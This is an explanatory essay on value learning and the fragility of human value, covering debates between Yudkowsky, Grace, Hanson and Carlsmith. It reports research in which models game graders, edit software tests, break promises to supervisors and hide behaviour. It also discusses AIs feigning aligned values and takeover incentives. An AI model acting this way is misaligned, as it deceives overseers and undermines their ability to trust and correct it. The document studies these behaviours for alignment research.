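*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a real case, however, in which trainers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. In another real case, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Once researchers know about such errors, they can move the coin or mix up the hospitals.

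### Categories that depend on what we value

That remedy requires people to know which examples are missing and how to label them. Yudkowsky argues that for a concept like "good" they often don't, because it is an "unnatural category", one whose border depends sensitively on people's complicated values. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn whether ending her life support was murder, no matter how many pictures it was given. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that make her case hard did not affect the labels.

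People overlook this problem because they apply such concepts without noticing the judgments involved. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face is not a smile. Yudkowsky suggests that it seems obvious because Hibbard knows he doesn't want his AI to make such faces.

This is a strong argument against a machine that learns only from labelled faces and voices. It is weaker against a language model, whose training text contains people's arguments about cases like Schiavo's as well as their verdicts. Such a model can often apply those arguments to a case nobody has labelled, which is partly why Matthew Barnett thought specifying human values had become much easier. It is harder to check a model's answers on cases far from anything people have discussed, because people would first have to decide those cases themselves.

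### A perfect smile detector

Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if the training worked, so that the machine counted as smiles exactly the expressions that Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies, all without misclassifying anything. A better detector would not prevent this, because smiles are good evidence of happiness only as long as nobody is producing them for their own sake.

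A commenter on *Magical Categories* thought the weak machine would have a different motive for behaving well. Pleasing its programmers would get it far fewer smiles than it could manufacture later, so it would mainly want to win their trust. It might even tell them that it understood the morality behind their interest in smiles.

### Faces with noses

Machines have become much better at learning complicated concepts since 2008. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, compares values to human faces. One could call faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all, but a website that generates portraits with a neural network almost never produces a badly deformed one. Grace thinks that leaving out an important value is a mistake people make when they write their values down from memory, just as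 a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose. If an AI learned her values as well as AI has learned faces, she finds it plausible that it would carry them out better than she does. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its trainers wanted.

Nate Soares replied that he would be impressed when the image that a machine rates most face-like looked human. The website's network had two parts during training: a generator that turned random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator that scored how real each picture looked. Grace's portraits are typical outputs of the generator. Soares meant the picture that would get the highest possible score from the discriminator, and people on both sides expected that picture to look horrifying.

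His critics answered that nobody generates faces that way. If you set the generator's random numbers to zero, their most probable value, you get an ordinary face. Soares's defenders said that typical results don't matter when an AI is trying to achieve something. They argued that someone who wants to write a really good essay searches for the one that best meets their standard of quality, not the most likely one, so the standard has to stay reliable under that search. One critic doubted that people search this way either, since nobody looks for the friend who would most strongly activate the part of their brain that recognises friends.

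Grace has shown that a learned concept need not lack an important part, but Soares is right about an AI that searches widely for whatever a learned judge scores highest. An AI could avoid the problem by staying close to familiar plans, as the generator stays close to familiar faces, but it would then miss plans that are excellent and unusual. A commenter reported that some planning systems already face this trade-off, and that giving the judge more weight produces higher-scoring but less realistic plans.

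### Serving the grader or the people behind it

Developers use judges of this kind to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader stands in for the people the model is supposed to serve. As long as the grader and those people agree, a model that has learned to do what the people want behaves just like one that has learned to do what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call the second tendency reward-seeking.

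In July 2026 they published a way to measure it, with the details in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards a certain style of Python code and users prefer the alternative. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. The measure is the difference between two rates:

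gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate of the style when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favours what the grader likes. The comparison needs another party whose preferences conflict with the grader's, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. The documents describe preferences but never show an AI acting on them, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, where a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

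They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run. It grew whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, while the gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and less certain on some others.

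In the more striking honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke it 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

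They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had rewarded for passing software tests until the models learned to edit the tests. On one question about coding style, the average gap was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps seem to reflect a broader tendency to please graders.

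The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways, although the researchers checked several alternative explanations and none accounted for the trend.

These results support Yudkowsky's claim that a model can learn different lessons from the same training signal. They fit less well with his diagnosis in *Magical Categories* that the real problem of Friendly AI is communicating what "good" covers. Novices, he says, see the problem as making an AI do what people want instead of following its own desires. In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 identifies what leadership wants but acts on something else. It recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, decides that it wants to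 complete the task, makes the promise and breaks it.

More examples may not fix this problem, although they could for the agent that ran right. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly gets the same high scores as a model with the intended values, so training does not penalise it. This is a practical form of the counting argument. If every label comes from the grader, the concept "whatever the grader approves of" fits all the labels, however many there are.

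Other unintended concepts fit the labelled examples as well as reward-seeking does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least comparably plausible. Current models may not have any one of these motives consistently. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that routinely write the expected test answers into their code or play down problems to score well, but calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent".

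Other recent experiments also found that models generalise beyond the particular behaviour that training rewarded. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model documents about the errors of the systems that score AI answers, and trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited others that they had left out of that training. Højmark and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues that training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for open cheating made it behave worse in unrelated situations.

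Developers can partly prevent that last effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that they want the behaviour they are about to reward. A model rewarded for the same cheating can then learn something less harmful, so what it learns depends on more than the labels. But Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that common remedies like this can leave the bad behaviour in place, hidden until something in the context triggers it.

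## Fun Theory and the argument that value is fragile

Yudkowsky thinks an AI whose training leaves it with slightly wrong values could easily make a worthless future rather than a good but imperfect one. His case draws on the Fun Theory posts.

### A very long life worth living

Fun Theory asks what would make a very long, safe life worth living, and whether people would ever run out of fun. According to the guide to the sequence on LessWrong's wiki, conservatives routinely treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending human life. The guide also mentions George Orwell's complaint that authors cannot imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. The test for any proposal is whether, on reflection, you would want it for yourself and others.

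Yudkowsky condensed his proposals into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), addressed to writers who want to invent a better world. He tells them to imagine a typical day in that world, not the moment when someone first hears about it. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that heaven has golden streets and no work, but living there might not be much fun after two months.

Yudkowsky thinks a typical day in utopia should include challenge. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he wants to remove drudgery to make room for better work. People also need new experiences, preferably ones they learn from. As they get smarter they get bored sooner, but they can also take on challenges they couldn't have understood before. They should therefore get smarter fast enough to make sense of their past experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb the change.

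Yudkowsky also wants people to plan their own futures under a few stable rules that apply to everyone, rather than have a powerful being arrange each life. Extra options can do harm, because an easy way around a challenge makes it feel less real even to someone who never takes it. Choices also need lasting consequences, since a series of great but unconnected video games does not make a life story. Finally, he thinks people need each other. Other minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, so he advises against giving people artificially perfect romantic partners.

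The evidence for these claims is what Yudkowsky and his readers find appealing on reflection, and readers did not always agree. In one of his laws, Yudkowsky claims that our world would horrify Benjamin Franklin in some ways because it has improved since Franklin's time. One reader asked how anyone could know that Franklin's moral thinking was not better than ours.

The guide concludes that because a worthwhile life has so many ingredients, a galaxy optimized for a randomly chosen utility function would very probably be worthless. But such a function would leave out nearly all of those ingredients, and the claim that value is fragile is a stronger one about an AI whose values include nearly all of them.

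### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues for the stronger claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals. He then imagines three minds that each lack one part of human value.

The mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. Another mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The last mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because he is still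 confused about consciousness.

Yudkowsky thinks that more than one omission would be this damaging, but he does not think that all of them would be. Losing humour may be less damaging. He wrote no law of fun about it, but he remarks that a world without laughter would be sad.

These cases will convince people who share Yudkowsky's reaction to them, but not everyone does. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that some of his friends are happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with wonderful experiences that have no contact with reality. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would also consider the future made by the mind without boredom superb.

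### Why other minds might never get bored

Yudkowsky argues that most optimizers would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found. So although a mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, he doesn't expect every intelligent mind to get bored.

Suppose an optimizer has ten options and a million turns. If each option always gives the same reward, it can try them all in ten turns and spend the other 999,990 on the best. If the rewards vary, it might try each option a thousand times to estimate the average, which uses 1% of its turns, and then repeat the apparent winner for the remaining 990,000. Exploring also becomes less worthwhile towards the end, when few turns remain to use a discovery. Humans, by contrast, want steady novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to evolution's tendency to turn useful means into ends.

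One reader of the post objected that a creature of roughly human intelligence that keeps doing the same thing has probably missed something better, so boredom would be widely useful. This is a good reason to expect long exploration in a complicated or changing world, but an optimizer that explores only to find better options will stop when further search is no longer worthwhile. Another reader asked how a paperclip maximizer could be dull if it had to master fusion, space travel and molecular engineering. The maximizer might well be interesting for a while, but it would have no reason to invent anything more once it had the best way to make paperclips.

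Yudkowsky gave a medium probability that an evolved alien species would have something like human boredom, but he thought a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or careless programming was unlikely to have it. He offered no calculation for either estimate.

### An answer to the cosmopolitan

Yudkowsky expects a critic to call this provincial. The critic can easily imagine a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like us but find great value in their own goals, and sees no reason to impose human prejudices on them. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, and he thinks the future will look like that "if things go right".

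But the wish for such a galaxy is a human value too. The critic has imagined aliens who enjoy their lives and take an interest in things, and has not considered a machine that experiences nothing, places no value on variety, and turns all matter into paperclips. Changing human morals for the better also requires a standard of "better", which Yudkowsky thinks exists only in human brains. Unless something with that standard shapes the future, there is nothing to make the future meet it.

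This is a good reply to anyone who would accept whatever happens, but it does not show how rarely other minds would have something we value. Hanson, who had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still rejected the conclusion, asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky answered that we call the result lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us. That explains the apparent luck, but other processes might still often produce minds that enjoy their lives.

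### How values combine

*Value is Complex and Fragile*, a chapter of a popular online book, begins with a man who asks his assistant to find him a bike. She sends bikes from all over the world, then expensive bikes in Oxford, then cheap children's bikes, and finally adult bikes that need repair. A bike that meets nearly all of his conditions is much worse for him than one that meets them all.

Whether a good future is like this depends on how its ingredients combine. In the following toy model, an AI has twelve units of resources to divide among three goods. Giving each good four units is ideal under all three rules in the table, although under the plain sum every division does equally well. An optimizer that ignores the third good gives six units to each of the others.

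| How value is calculated | Units 4, 4, 4 | Units 6, 6, 0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the amounts | 64 | 0 | 100% |
| Sum of their square roots | 6 | about 4.9 | about 18% |
| Plain sum | 12 | 12 | none |

So the same omission can destroy everything or nothing. Yudkowsky's earlier remark that human value is just the sum of many values would make value robust if taken literally, but he probably did not mean it as a formula. Fun Theory gives him a better argument that human value is something like the product of these values. Novelty affects how much the thousandth repetition of any pleasure is worth, so it is not simply one more pleasure. Likewise, lasting consequences affect how much an adventure is worth.

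Even with the product, undervaluing a good does much less harm than leaving it out. Suppose the AI maximizes the first amount times the second times the square root of the third, which gives the third good half its proper weight. It will choose 4.8, 4.8 and 2.4 units, for a true value of about 55, or 86% of the maximum.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with noticing that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small change. He also quotes Yudkowsky's broader claim that if someone has an exact 1000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of the resulting future "falls off rapidly". The toy model doesn't support that claim when only the weights are wrong. The claim is more plausible when the error replaces one good with a counterfeit, such as the feeling of discovery without a discovery.

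### What counts as a small change

*On the fragility of values*, a post on LessWrong, uses a different toy model. Its utility function U has a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy, and equals whichever component is lowest. A second function, V, is the same except that its designer forgot autonomy. An AI that maximizes V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U will probably be zero too.

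Now take the complete function U and add an error W that is always between 0 and 1. Let A be the best outcome according to U, and B the best according to U + W. Since the AI prefers B,

U(B) + W(B) ≥ U(A) + W(A), so U(B) ≥ U(A) − 1.

The AI therefore loses at most one unit of U, however hard it optimizes. The post concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them but fairly robust once a utility function contains them all.

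One commenter complained that the model's use of a minimum can make an AI refuse enormous improvements to most values because of a tiny loss in one. Another pointed out that things nobody is maximizing can still be plentiful, as carbon dioxide is in the modern world. The post's author replied that most things are not by-products of this kind, since industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules.

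V differs from U by one missing word, yet the two functions assign vastly different values to some outcomes. W may take pages to write down but do little harm. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives a more extreme example: putting a minus sign in front of a utility function is a tiny edit, but it makes the AI aim for the worst possible outcome. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, therefore argued that people had not settled what "distance" between values means. Two descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in the terms a neural network uses.

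Alex Turner, another safety researcher, thought this was only part of the problem. He treated fragility as how much the goodness of the outcome changes when something about the starting point changes. A relentless maximizer and a milder optimizer could start with the same flawed values and produce very different futures. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which errors someone means and how hard the AI will optimize.

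The closest Carlsmith has found to a general argument is extremal Goodhart, a version of the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. Two utility functions may agree closely across familiar situations but be unrelated across the far larger space that an extreme optimizer searches. If so, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is no better by the right one than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because it still needs an account of when and why the functions stop agreeing. They cannot diverge badly if the error is small everywhere, as with W, but they can if it is small only in the situations people have checked.

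### Time to correct mistakes

Grace raised a more practical doubt in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). If an AI does not take over abruptly, people can keep changing it, giving it different work and building new systems. The outcome then depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. She also thought the remaining errors might be small enough for people to recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible.

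Her critics replied that some errors are hard to correct. If an AI were only pretending to share its makers' values, training would no longer keep its values close to theirs, and its values could be very different without anyone noticing. Wei Dai worried that advanced AI might be the last good opportunity to get values right, which would make any remaining errors permanent. These replies show that gradual progress helps only if people can see the errors and still have the power to fix them. They do not refute Grace, because both depend on how AI develops.

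### Later versions and Hanson's objection

In 2011 Yudkowsky turned the argument into a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, which argues that building a Friendly AI is possible but not simple, and that a wise strategy would have the AI learn human values in detail and refine them from there. In 2013 he listed fragility and complexity as separate theses among the five behind his institute's work. He wrote that getting 90% of a goal system right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not reach someone 90% similar to him.

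In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on how far an AI's values will be from ours. In passages that Hanson quotes, they call an AI's mature preferences "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They compare human values to those of an imaginary species much like the Pebblesorters. They think a machine could feel joy only if people carefully crafted it to. If AIs end up that different from us, it matters less whether a near miss would be ruinous.

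Hanson reviewed the book on the day it came out, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He argues that its reasoning proves too much, because it would also imply that human descendants, who will change through culture and selection, would lose all joy and kill anyone weaker. He doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds, that training provides no evidence of what a mind will later want, and that people can influence AIs only at the start.

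A reply under the review compared values to the design of an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can change the blueprint safely. This is a fair answer for changes that people choose with their values in mind. But nobody designs most cultural change, so a defender of fragility should worry about that too. For AI, much depends on how closely training resembles engineering. Training is clearly not random, but developers cannot yet choose a model's motives the way an engineer chooses a part.

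Hanson had long preferred a different approach. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he points out that people use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with others who think and act differently. In *Prefer Law to Values* he asks for robots that are as capable as possible and obey the law. He means this for the period before robots become vastly more capable than humans, so it doesn't settle what would happen if one AI could ignore everybody else. Having several such AIs might not help either. Carlsmith imagines a universe divided among machines that make paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which seems no better than one full of paperclips.

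### Fragility between humans

If tiny differences in values ruin the future, other people's values might ruin it too. Carlsmith points out that nothing in the argument from extremal Goodhart is specific to AI. Two people who both want to maximize pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each could find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map.

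Carlsmith, like Muehlhauser, has seen no good argument that humans would agree if they thought long enough, but he does not conclude that only his own values are safe. He thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If differences between humans do less damage than the fragility argument implies, he thinks the same may be true of some differences between humans and AIs. However, evidence from ordinary human life is limited because no one has ever had the power to optimize a galaxy.

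Carlsmith has also argued that the case for expecting an AI takeover may not depend on value being fragile. Suppose a world run by humans would give an AI 99% of the value it could get. If taking over were easy and nearly certain to succeed, and the AI had no objection to the means, it might take over to get the remaining 1%. Fragility matters more when a takeover would be risky, because an AI that thought a human future would be almost worthless would have much more reason to take the risk. Carlsmith suggests reducing that incentive by sharing power with AIs and making believable promises to give them some of what they want.

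*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, extends the worry to futures that humans control. It argues that even a free and prosperous civilization could miss most of the value it could achieve through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. It also considers that value may behave like a product of many factors. If there are five factors and each reaches 80% of its best level, the total is only about 33% of the maximum, even though no factor is missing. But a third of an enormous amount could still be far better than the present world, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that a future without boredom would contain almost nothing of value.
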